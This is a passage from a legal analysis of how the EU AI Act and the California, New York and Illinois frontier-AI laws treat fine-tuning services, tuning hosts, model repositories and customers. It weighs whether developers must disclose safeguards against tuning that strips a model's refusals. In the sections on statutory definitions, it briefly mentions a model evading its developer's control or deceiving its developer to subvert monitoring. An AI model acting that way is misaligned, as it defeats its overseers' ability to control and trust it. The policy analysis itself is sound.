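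They searched the repositories' description pages (cards), user discussions and commit messages for different names for the Act, its abbreviation "AIA" and its official number. Two people independently labelled all 3,332 matches and agreed on 96% of them. They discarded more than half, mainly because "AIA" also matched unrelated text, such as the language code for Arosi.

| Where they searched | Items searched | Items that refer to the Act | Most common type of reference |
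|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | About 4.2 million | 1,394 | Statements about compliance or responsibility (81%) |
| Discussions | About 1.1 million | 41 | Statements about compliance or responsibility (39%) |
| Commits | About 72 million | 132 | Statements about compliance or responsibility (48%) |

Only about one model card in 3,000 mentions the AI Act. Most of these contain a sentence or short paragraph claiming that the model complies or that users are responsible for complying. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that these statements focus on who is responsible, not on how anyone complies. One card describes its model as a fine-tuned adapter, a small set of extra weights, provided "under the AI Act framework", a phrase that doesn't explain how the tuning affected the model's refusals.

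Nine cards claim that the Act, or part of it, does not apply. One owner argued that the model was not general-purpose because its training compute was below 10^23 FLOP, and described that figure as the Act's threshold, but it comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, which allow exceptions.

Users pointed out possible violations in 15 of the 41 relevant discussions, but the same person started ten of those 15, and other users reported that person as spam in three. Most of the remaining complaints concerned licences and copyright. On this evidence, repositories cannot rely on their users to find models with weakened safeguards.

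These results do not show how many uploaders break the law. An uploader can comply without naming the Act, for example by publishing a training summary, and naming it does not guarantee compliance. The study also left out text in other languages and repositories that restrict access. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues call compliance documentation on Hugging Face insufficient, but the low share of cards that name the Act is weak evidence for this, because many uploaders probably have no duties under Article 53. Williams and colleagues noted that many of the 900,000 models then on the site seemed to be modified versions of other models. Probably few of those modifications crossed the one-third threshold.

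An earlier study by Mamirov and colleagues is more relevant to safeguards. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, the team scored 100 model cards against the AI Act's documentation requirements for high-risk systems and found that the cards usually gave technical details but largely lacked safety information. Those requirements do not apply to most models on the site, but the result suggests that people who download a model seldom learn from its card how safe it is.

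### Proposals for duties on hosts

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want repositories to help uploaders comply. A repository could automatically check whether a model needs documentation under the Act, look for it on the model card, and prompt the owner to add whatever is missing. They compare this to the way GitHub, a site for sharing software, warns developers about insecure components in their code. Repositories could also offer templates.

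A check for missing documents would be easy to run on millions of models, but it would not show whether a model still refuses harmful requests. A template could include fields for the model the uploader started from and whether anyone tested its refusals after tuning. Most owners could legally leave those fields blank, but people considering the model could at least take a blank field as a warning.

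Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also argue that acting is in repositories' own interest because they might be legally exposed when users do not comply. Such exposure seems unlikely under the rules for general-purpose models, since the Commission treats the uploader as the provider. The risk is greater under the DSA, which protects a host from liability for illegal content only if it does not know about the content or removes it promptly after learning of it.

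Identifying customers would go further. Heim and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that computing providers should keep records and verify their customers' activities, so that regulators can use the providers as intermediaries. A fine-tuning service could record who ordered each job, check that the business exists, and ask what the model is for. If a tuned model later caused harm, an authority could trace the customer. The service could also notice when someone whose files it had rejected opened a second account.

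Heim and colleagues designed their approach for very large training runs, which a cloud company can recognise from the amount of computing used, without reading the customer's data. Harmful tuning does not stand out in this way. The Lyon company's job would take about six hours on a single data-centre chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A duty that applied only above a high compute threshold would miss it, while one that covered every job would require hosts to identify large numbers of harmless customers. Identifying a customer also does not reveal what is in the training file, so identification would have to be combined with screening to prevent much harm.

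A broader proposal would give tuning hosts the duties that Williams and colleagues suggest for original developers, such as vetting customers and monitoring tuning jobs for weapons-related data. It could also require hosts to report to the AI Office on how these checks work. The case for this is strongest for open-weight models, because the host sees the training file and the original developer never does. Williams and colleagues' objection that there are so many modifiers is weaker for hosts. Their industry overview names only GitHub, Hugging Face, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure as examples of companies that make models available to modifiers, and a few large companies would be much easier to supervise than thousands of small ones.

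Concerns about cost and innovation still apply. Large cloud companies already screen files and could adapt to new rules fairly easily, but a small host might have to stop offering tuning, which would leave customers with less choice. Researchers who weaken a model's refusals to study them would need an exception. Businesses may also be unwilling to let a host inspect confidential training data more closely than it does now.

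The most serious objection to imposing duties on hosts is that anyone can download an open-weight model, so an attacker who fails a host's checks can tune it on rented servers or their own hardware. The duties would therefore do little to stop skilled attackers, though they might stop people who lack the skill to run the training themselves. They would also help honest customers like the company in Lyon, which would have no reason to avoid a safety test and would probably want to see the result.

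## Does California's SB 53 require disclosure of fine-tuning safeguards?

SB 53 does not expressly require disclosure of fine-tuning safeguards. It requires the biggest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and safeguards on customer tuning can fall under several of the topics they must cover, though none of those topics mentions tuning. A developer that doesn't disclose these safeguards probably still complies with the act unless it relies on them to prevent a catastrophe. Resellers, tuning hosts, repositories and tuning customers generally have no obligations under the act for models that other companies trained. The main uncertainty is whether people who tune the very largest open-weight models do.

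### Which models and developers the act covers

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), as enacted, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started training, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power for it. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

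The threshold is ten times the one for systemic risk in the EU. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples took only about a sixteenth of what SB 53 requires. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would cross the line:

6 × 500 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

SB 53 does not require a developer to cover a tunable model in any document if the model is below the threshold, no matter how dangerous it becomes after tuning. The smaller models that services usually offer for tuning may well be below the threshold.

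The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has made a frontier model. Customers' fine-tuning jobs will rarely push a model over the threshold, because they add so little compute.

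SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A developer that lets customers tune its frontier model is therefore deploying it, even if the customers never receive the weights. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the frontier model. That exclusion would apply to an outside laboratory that tunes the model to test it, but not normally to a business that tunes it for its own product.

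A risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and if the way a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model would contribute materially to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
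- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Deployment includes giving customers access to modify a model, so if a customer fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals and then uses it to build a weapon, that could count as part of the developer's own catastrophic risk. The developer cannot exclude such a case just because the customer supplied the training file.

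### What the framework must cover

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics. The table shows which of these topics could involve fine-tuning safeguards.

| Topic of the framework | Could it include fine-tuning safeguards? |
|---|---|
| National and international standards and industry best practices | Only if a standard or practice covers tuning |
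| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer assesses them | Partly, for instance whether testers tune the model to find out what it can do |
| Mitigations based on the results of those assessments | Yes, including customer vetting, data screening and tests of tuned models |
| Review of assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively internally | Yes, because deployment includes making the model available for modification |
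| Third parties that assess risks and the effectiveness of mitigations | Yes, if they try to get past the tuning safeguards |
| Updates to the framework, and how the developer decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report | Yes, including whether customers' tuned copies count |
| Cybersecurity that protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer | Barely, because tuning customers normally have permission |
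| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Partly, such as monitoring tuned models and tracing customers |
| Internal governance to ensure that the developer carries out these processes | Partly, such as who is responsible for tuning checks |
| Catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models | No |

A developer would most naturally describe fine-tuning safeguards under the topic of mitigations, but the act ties that topic to the developer's own assessments. If an assessment finds that a model could give expert help with a biological weapon, the developer must describe how it applies mitigations to that risk. If the assessment finds no such capability, the developer may have no mitigations to describe.

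SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its mitigations as part of a decision to deploy a model. On the wording, a decision to let customers fine-tune a model the developer already sells access to should go through the same review, because it makes the model available for modification. However, a framework could meet this requirement with a general sentence about reviewing safeguards before any deployment, without mentioning fine-tuning.

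The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### What the transparency report must contain

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. It can include this information in a system card or model card, which developers usually use to describe a new model. Large frontier developers must include more information.

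| Content | Who must include it | Could it include fine-tuning safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's website and a way for people to contact it | All frontier developers | No, though a customer could use the contact to ask about them |
| Release date, languages and types of output | All frontier developers | No |
| Intended uses | All frontier developers | Hardly; tuning could appear as an intended use |
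| Generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use | All frontier developers | Partly, such as a ban on harmful tuning, but not how the developer enforces it |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Large frontier developers only | Yes, if the assessments covered tuning |
| The extent to which third-party evaluators were involved | Large frontier developers only | Barely, because the extent of their work need not reveal what they tested |
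| Other steps taken to fulfil the framework for this model | Large frontier developers only | Yes, if the framework includes tuning safeguards |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that all frontier developers must provide summaries of their risk assessments, but the enacted text requires them only from large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and offers fine-tuning could therefore publish a complete report without mentioning safety tests. The act also sets no deadline for answering messages sent to the contact address, while the EU's Code of Practice sets one of 14 days.

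The act does not define "substantial modification." The developer explains in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so it can largely set its own threshold. *California SB 53*, a compliance guide from the law firm Nelson Mullins, suggests that companies define the term in their internal policies and gives fine-tuning as an example of what it might include.

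That example probably concerns the developer's own tuning. *More on SB 53*, a blog post written before the bill became law, asks whether changes by an unaffiliated third party would also oblige the original developer to publish a report. Because the original developer may not know about the change or who made it, the post proposes a sentence to exclude such changes. The enacted text does not include that sentence, but it mostly solves the problem by placing the duty on a frontier developer that deploys the modified version. When someone downloads an open-weight model, changes it and offers it to others, the original developer has not deployed that version.

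A fine-tuning service run by the developer is a harder case, because the developer makes the tuned copy available to the customer who ordered it. Under a literal reading, this is deployment to a third party, and a tuned copy that no longer refuses dangerous requests looks substantially modified. A developer with a large service would then have to publish thousands of reports, some of which would reveal what its customers are building. The Legislature is unlikely to have intended this. A developer could avoid the problem by stating in its framework that customers' tuned copies do not need separate reports, and explaining why would help readers.

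Opening a tuning service for a model already on sale does not seem to require a new transparency report either. The service is a new way of deploying the model, but the model itself is neither new nor substantially modified when the service opens. In the earlier EU example, the same decision gave the developer good reason to update its Model Report. In California, the developer's framework would cover the decision only in general terms, and the public might not see any new disclosure.

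### Would silence about tuning breach the act?

A large frontier developer that lets customers fine-tune a frontier model would arguably breach SB 53 if its published framework didn't mention fine-tuning. The act's definition of deployment expressly includes access for modification, so a framework that describes safeguards only for ordinary use covers only part of the developer's approach to deployment. The omission would matter most if the mitigations it described relied on refusals, which customers might be able to train away. Section 5 also requires the act to be construed liberally to serve its purposes, and the findings in section 1 include public access to information about frontier AI.

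The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, offers some support for this. It quotes the expert group whose report inspired the bill, which argued that other companies in the supply chain can learn from information about mitigations how to adapt their own safety practices. A company that resells tuning or builds on a tuned model could use this information.

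The case against a breach is stronger. The act requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but not to list every mitigation or every way of accessing a model. The Legislature mentioned fine-tuning in its definition of a frontier model, so it could easily have listed it among the ten topics. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

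The bill's history supports the same reading. The digests on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier version would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The Legislature replaced that wording with the more general framework. Because lawmakers removed this broader demand for detail, a court would have difficulty reading a specific duty to discuss fine-tuning into the act.

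On balance, a developer does not breach SB 53 merely by failing to mention its fine-tuning safeguards. The omission probably becomes a breach when the developer's own assessment finds that a tuned model could cause a catastrophe and the developer relies on those safeguards to prevent it. The safeguards are then a central part of how it applies mitigations, and a description that omits them would be hard to defend. Even then, one sentence saying that the company screens training files and tests tuned models for weapons-related abilities would probably be enough. The act does not require developers to disclose the rejection rates, thresholds or error rates that would show whether the screening works.

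### How far the developer controls what it discloses

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most harms that tuning services screen for today. A tuned model that writes hate speech or sexual content is very unlikely to cause 50 deaths, so the framework does not have to cover how the service prevents such content. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) object more generally that the definition leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental harm.

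Even weapons-related content does not always count as a catastrophic risk, because the act excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could argue that a tuned model that repeats a chemistry textbook adds no catastrophic risk, but the argument would fail if the model turned scattered facts into usable expert instructions. The committee's analysis makes a similar distinction between a search engine, which points people to information, and a model that guides them through making a new pathogen.

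The developer also sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It might require mitigations only when a model gives substantial help to someone with no scientific training, and measure this on the untuned model, which refuses to answer. The assessment would then find little risk, and the framework would include little about fine-tuning. A careful developer would test a version without refusals, as the EU's Code of Practice calls for, but SB 53 does not prescribe a testing method.

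A developer may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Exact screening thresholds would often qualify for redaction, since attackers could exploit them. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

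If a developer gives notice that it has redacted details of its tuning checks, readers can at least learn from the notice that the checks exist. A developer that never wrote about tuning has nothing to redact, so there is no notice. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted documents. SB 53 has no similar provision, so the Attorney General would presumably need to use general investigative powers.

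### Reports to the Office of Emergency Services

The California Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of report, and neither routinely describes fine-tuning safeguards. In one, large frontier developers summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Customers' use of a fine-tuned model is not internal use, but a summary could cover research in which a developer's own staff used a frontier model they had fine-tuned to remove its refusals.

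All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
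- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Harmful tuning through a commercial service could fall under the first kind of incident, but only if the tuning was unauthorised. For example, a customer might tune a frontier model on a hosted service and use it to poison one person. If the customer hacked someone else's account to tune the model, the modification was clearly unauthorised and the developer must report it. If the customer used an ordinary account and lied about the purpose, the developer could argue that it had authorised the job, while the Attorney General could reply that the permission didn't cover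 harmful tuning. If there were more than 50 victims, the second kind of incident would probably apply, and whether the tuning was authorised would matter less.

If a researcher uses a tuning service to remove a model's refusals and harms nobody, that is not an incident under either of these provisions. According to the committee's analysis, this limit came from late changes to the bill that restricted some incident categories to events that cause harm. The Office may therefore not learn about a serious weakness until someone has exploited it.

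Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal described on Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The act requires the report form to cover the date, a short description of the incident, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. It does not require the form to cover which safeguards failed. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, although Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so readers are unlikely to be able to tell which tuning service was involved in an incident.

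### False statements, employees and penalties

SB 53's ban on false statements may do more than its reporting duties to make companies' disclosures about fine-tuning accurate. The law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading claims about the catastrophic risks of their frontier models or how they manage those risks. It also bars large frontier developers from misleading people about whether they follow their framework. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

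The rule also covers statements outside the documents that the act requires. For example, a customer manual for a frontier model might claim that the service blocks every training file about nerve agents. That claim could be unlawful if the developer knew that the filter checked only for violence and sexual content. For this reason, Nelson Mullins advises companies to review press releases, blog posts and investor materials as well as model cards. The rule would not cover a claim about screening for hate speech, because it does not concern catastrophic risk.

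A developer could also mislead readers by staying silent about fine-tuning. It might announce that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon because it refuses all such requests, while selling a service that lets customers remove the refusals. The statement might be true of the original model but would give readers the wrong idea of the risk. Such a statement seems a better basis for a complaint than the paragraph missing from the framework.

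A large frontier developer can also violate the act by failing to follow its own framework. If it promises to test every tuned model for weapons-related abilities and then tests one in ten, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. But a developer that makes no commitment on tuning avoids this risk, so a cautious legal department may prefer a vague framework, or may remove a detailed promise at the next update and publish a justification.

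Regulators can also get information from employees. Frontier developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting certain dangers or violations to the Attorney General or a federal authority. This could cover someone who runs the checks on tuned models. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is breaking the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

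SB 53's whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models in general, not just frontier models. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore be protected when reporting a danger from fine-tuning one of its smaller models, even though the developer need not mention that model in its framework. The provisions don't protect staff at a company that hosts fine-tuning but has never trained a frontier model, although California's general whistleblower law may help them.

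The civil penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, so a customer who relied on a false claim about tuning cannot sue under this provision. The bill originally set the maximum at $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover.

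SB 53's penalty applies only to large frontier developers, though smaller ones must also publish the basic transparency report and report incidents.

### How the act treats each participant in fine-tuning

Only someone who has trained a frontier model or initiated its training can be a frontier developer. The table shows how this applies to the companies and people involved in tuning, but it does not resolve the case of very large open-weight models.

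| Participant | Frontier developer because of the tuned model? | What it must disclose under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-run service | Yes, if the company used more than 10^26 operations to train the model | Basic transparency report; also a framework and risk summaries if the developer is large |
| Cloud reseller | No | Nothing about the licensed model |
| Open-weight tuning host | Almost certainly not, unless it trained the original itself | Nothing about its tuning safeguards |
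| Model repository | No | Nothing about the models it stores |
| Tuning customer | Almost certainly not | Nothing about its data or the tuned model |

A reseller may still be a frontier developer because of a model it trained itself. If so, its framework must cover its own frontier models, but a model it only licenses belongs more naturally in the original developer's framework. If a customer tunes an OpenAI model on Microsoft's platform, OpenAI's framework might therefore cover the model but not describe Microsoft's screening. The act gives OpenAI no right to demand that information from Microsoft, just as the EU rules give developers no such right against resellers.

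Being under common control with a frontier developer does not by itself make a company a frontier developer. The act counts the revenue of these affiliates in determining whether a frontier developer is large. A company that pays another to train a frontier model from scratch may be a frontier developer, however, because it may have initiated the training.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a frontier developer's storage of a frontier model. A repository does not become a frontier developer merely by storing other people's models.

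### Does tuning a very large open model make someone a frontier developer?

Suppose someone publishes the weights of a 500-billion-parameter model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A retailer with $2 billion in yearly revenue downloads the model and fine-tunes it on 20 million tokens of customer correspondence. The fine-tuning takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, about half a millionth of the original training compute. If this makes the retailer a frontier developer, its revenue makes it a large frontier developer, and it must publish a framework even if nobody outside the company uses the tuned model.

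One can argue that it does. The tuned model is probably a frontier model, because the compute calculation expressly includes the original training run and the total is above 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning is a form of training, so the retailer has arguably "trained" a frontier model. The definition of a frontier developer also refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which count all the training together. A reader commenting on *More on SB 53* makes this point by asking why someone who is fine-tuning should leave out the compute of the original run.

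Some legal guides encourage this reading. Nelson Mullins tells companies to list every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate its cumulative compute. If the total is above the threshold, the next step is to treat the company as a frontier developer. A lawyer who followed these steps literally would tell the retailer that the act applies. The Future of Privacy Forum also describes the compute as cumulative but does not discuss companies that tune another developer's model.

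Counting compute cumulatively makes sense because, if only the first training run counted, a company could stop just below 10^26 operations and do the rest of the training as "fine-tuning". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists fine-tuning among the ways developers might escape rules based on training compute.

The opposite reading counts only the compute that a developer used itself. A frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The retailer used 6 × 10^19 operations, and the original developer used the rest. *More on SB 53* takes this view and concludes that companies which customise someone else's model have no obligations under the bill.

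The narrow reading fits the wording better. If some training on a model whose total exceeds 10^26 operations were enough, the definition could have stopped after "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and the words about what the person has used would add nothing. The rule on cumulative compute still has a purpose under this reading, because it covers a developer that splits its own training into stages.

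The Assembly committee read the definition similarly. Its analysis describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required" to meet the threshold. A company with one rented server lacks that access. The Legislature also wrote in the act's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the broad reading would burden them whenever they tuned a large enough open model.

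The broad reading would also produce odd results for bigger companies. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Any of them could become a large frontier developer by tuning a sufficiently large open model once. Even SB 1047, the stricter bill that the Governor vetoed, would have imposed a developer's duties on anyone who tuned a model only if they used a minimum amount of compute. The Legislature probably did not mean to remove that minimum in a bill that the committee called much narrower.

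The retailer is therefore almost certainly not a frontier developer. The same goes for a host that runs the job for it, even if the host runs thousands of such jobs, because it does not use 10^26 operations to train any one model. Publishing the tuned model on a repository does not make someone a frontier developer either.

The narrow reading leaves a gap. If one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer because neither used enough compute by itself. A court that wanted to close this gap could rely on the act's instruction to interpret it liberally. It might then treat a company that modifies a model with a very large amount of compute as a frontier developer, and still exclude the retailer because adding half a millionth of the original compute is not what the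 Legislature meant by training a frontier model. But the definition has no intermediate threshold for a court to apply.

If the broad reading prevailed, it would lead to more disclosure about fine-tuning than anything else in the act. The retailer would have to describe its approach to mitigations for a model it had tuned itself. If it offered the model to others and the changes were substantial, it would also have to summarise its risk assessments. Most such companies would probably respond by choosing a smaller model.

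### Official guidance in 2026

The California Department of Technology's guidance, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, repeats the statutory definitions without explaining whose compute counts. The department accepted public input on changing the definitions until 1 June 2026 and must send its recommendations to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether people can tell before training or deploying a model that the act will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. It could recommend excluding light fine-tuning or setting a separate threshold for those who modify other people's models, but only the Legislature can change the definitions.

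The National Law Review's July 2026 overview, *California's SB 53*, describes the definitions and main duties much as the Legislature passed them in 2025 and gives no separate rule for fine-tuning. It predicts that the definitions will expand over time. A lower compute threshold would bring more tunable models under the act, but developers could still omit fine-tuning from their frameworks unless the Legislature added it to the topics that frameworks must cover.

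## Do other US state laws reach hosting platforms or tuning customers?

Two other California laws do, but neither requires disclosure of fine-tuning safeguards. AB 2013 can require a tuning customer to publish a description of its training data. From January 2027, AB 853 forbids model repositories from knowingly offering image, video or audio generators that do not mark their output. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 deal more directly with safety measures, but they apply to the same few developers as SB 53. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028, which could check whether a developer has kept any promises it has made about tuning. Congress had not overridden any of these laws by early December 2026.

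### Whom New York and Illinois cover

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and agreed amendments to it in March 2026. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought the act much closer to California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, they replaced the act's compute-based definition of large frontier developers with California's revenue test of $500 million.

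The RAISE Act's definition of a frontier developer now matches California's too, so the Act excludes resellers, tuning hosts, repositories and ordinary tuning customers for the same reason SB 53 does.

An earlier version of the bill, on the New York State Senate's website, would have covered more of the models that customers tune. It also treated a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from one, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Developers often make their cheaper models this way, and they are most willing to let customers tune those models. The amended act covers a distilled model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

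The act requires only large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Its penalty clause is worded more broadly, setting a fine of $1,000 a day for "any person" who does so with a "large frontier model" without a current filing. The act does not define "large frontier model", and a reseller could be said to deploy one. But the fine is for failing to file as the section requires, so it seems not to apply to resellers that aren't large frontier developers. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts, so it would not reveal anything about safeguards.

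Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one. It omits California's wording about what the person "has used, or intends to use". That wording was the best reason to think that lightly tuning a very large open model does not make a retailer a frontier developer.

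The retailer in the earlier example is probably not covered in Illinois either. "Using computing power" most naturally describes what the person does when training, and the retailer used 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. A lawyer could still argue that the phrase describes the finished model, whose total is above the threshold. That argument is somewhat easier to make in Illinois than in California, though it would lead to the same odd results.

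### How the two laws treat tuned models

Both laws copy SB 53's rule for counting compute and its definition of deployment, so a developer that lets others tune a frontier model is deploying it. Like SB 53, they leave open whether a customer's tuned copy needs its own transparency report.

The Illinois act also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving less powerful foundation models that fall below the threshold. Such an incident could involve a small model that a customer has tuned to help with an attack.

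New York's act preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person is responsible for a catastrophe or a critical safety incident. If a tuned model caused the harm, the developer would probably blame the customer who tuned it. This provision gives developers a good reason to keep records of who ordered each tuning job and what the training file contained, but it does not require them to show those records to anyone before a dispute.

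### What developers must publish

The table compares the three laws.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary tuning customers and hosts | Almost certainly not covered | Almost certainly not covered | Probably not covered; wording less explicit |
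| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Fine-tuning safeguards as a separate topic | No | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

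The most important difference between New York's law and California's SB 53 is that New York requires detail (New York State Senate, *Section 1421 Transparency requirements*, 2026). California's Legislature considered a similar requirement but dropped it, which is a strong reason to conclude that SB 53 lets developers say very little about tuning. That reasoning does not apply to New York. If a developer relies on screening and tests of tuned models to prevent a catastrophe, one sentence saying that it screens and tests is hardly a detailed description of how it applies mitigations.

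As in California, a developer can still leave fine-tuning out of its disclosures if its own assessment finds no dangerous capability, and it can redact sensitive details. Readers could reasonably expect to learn which kinds of content the service screens for and when it tests a tuned model, but probably not the thresholds.

Developers are likely to write one framework for the whole country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as "a de facto national compliance standard". If that is right, New York's wording may also determine how much readers in California and Illinois learn.

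New York's regulator can also add to the requirements without a new statute. Under the bill text published by the New York State Senate, an office within the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. For example, it could require frontier developers to report how often their screening accepts harmful training files. It would have a weaker legal basis for imposing this on a reseller or host, since the act gives duties only to developers.

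Illinois does not require a framework until 2028, but its law sets no such delay for transparency reports, so these appear to be due from January 2027. Large developers must include summaries of the risk assessments carried out under their framework. The one-year gap should cause little trouble, because these companies already need a framework in California. The summaries must be machine-readable, so researchers could fairly easily search them for any mention of fine-tuning.

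### The Illinois audit

A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted in July 2026 that this duty had "no analog in California or New York law". The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

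The audit covers compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency reports. That section also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the auditor reviews fine-tuning safeguards if the framework mentions them. If it doesn't, the auditor could at most object that the developer's account of its mitigations is incomplete.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every customer's tuned copy of its frontier model for help with biological weapons before the customer can use it. The auditor picks 500 tuning jobs from 2028 and finds no record of a test for 40 of them. The audit report must describe material deviations like this, explain them and recommend improvements where applicable. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management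 agency and the Attorney General. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty because the developer did not follow its framework.

The same audit could miss a worse problem, such as test questions that are too easy to reveal a dangerous model. The developer would still have kept its promise if it ran all 500 tests. The act does not require the auditor to tune a model on harmful data and see whether the service catches it. And if a service keeps only the final verdict, as Microsoft does, an auditor can confirm little more than that a test took place.

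The auditor may be the only outsider who sees the full evidence. Developers must give the auditor unredacted versions of what they publish and any other material the audit reasonably requires, though they may require the auditor to review it at their offices and restrict note-taking. The agency and the Attorney General are entitled only to the redacted report. The audit therefore makes developers' published claims more trustworthy but doesn't require them to publish more about their safeguards.

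### California's laws on auditors

In September 2026, California adopted two laws of its own on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. They could help a fine-tuning service find a recognised outsider to examine its screening and tests, but only if someone commissions the examination. SB 53 does not require large developers to hire an auditor, and a reseller or tuning host has no framework under SB 53 for an auditor to check. Business customers could ask for an audit in their contracts, and large customers would have the best chance of getting one.

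### AB 2013 and the tuning customer

AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish documentation of their training data since 1 January 2026. It has no compute or revenue threshold. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024), defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system or service for use by members of the public. A modification is substantial if it materially changes the system's functionality or performance, "including the results of retraining or fine tuning".

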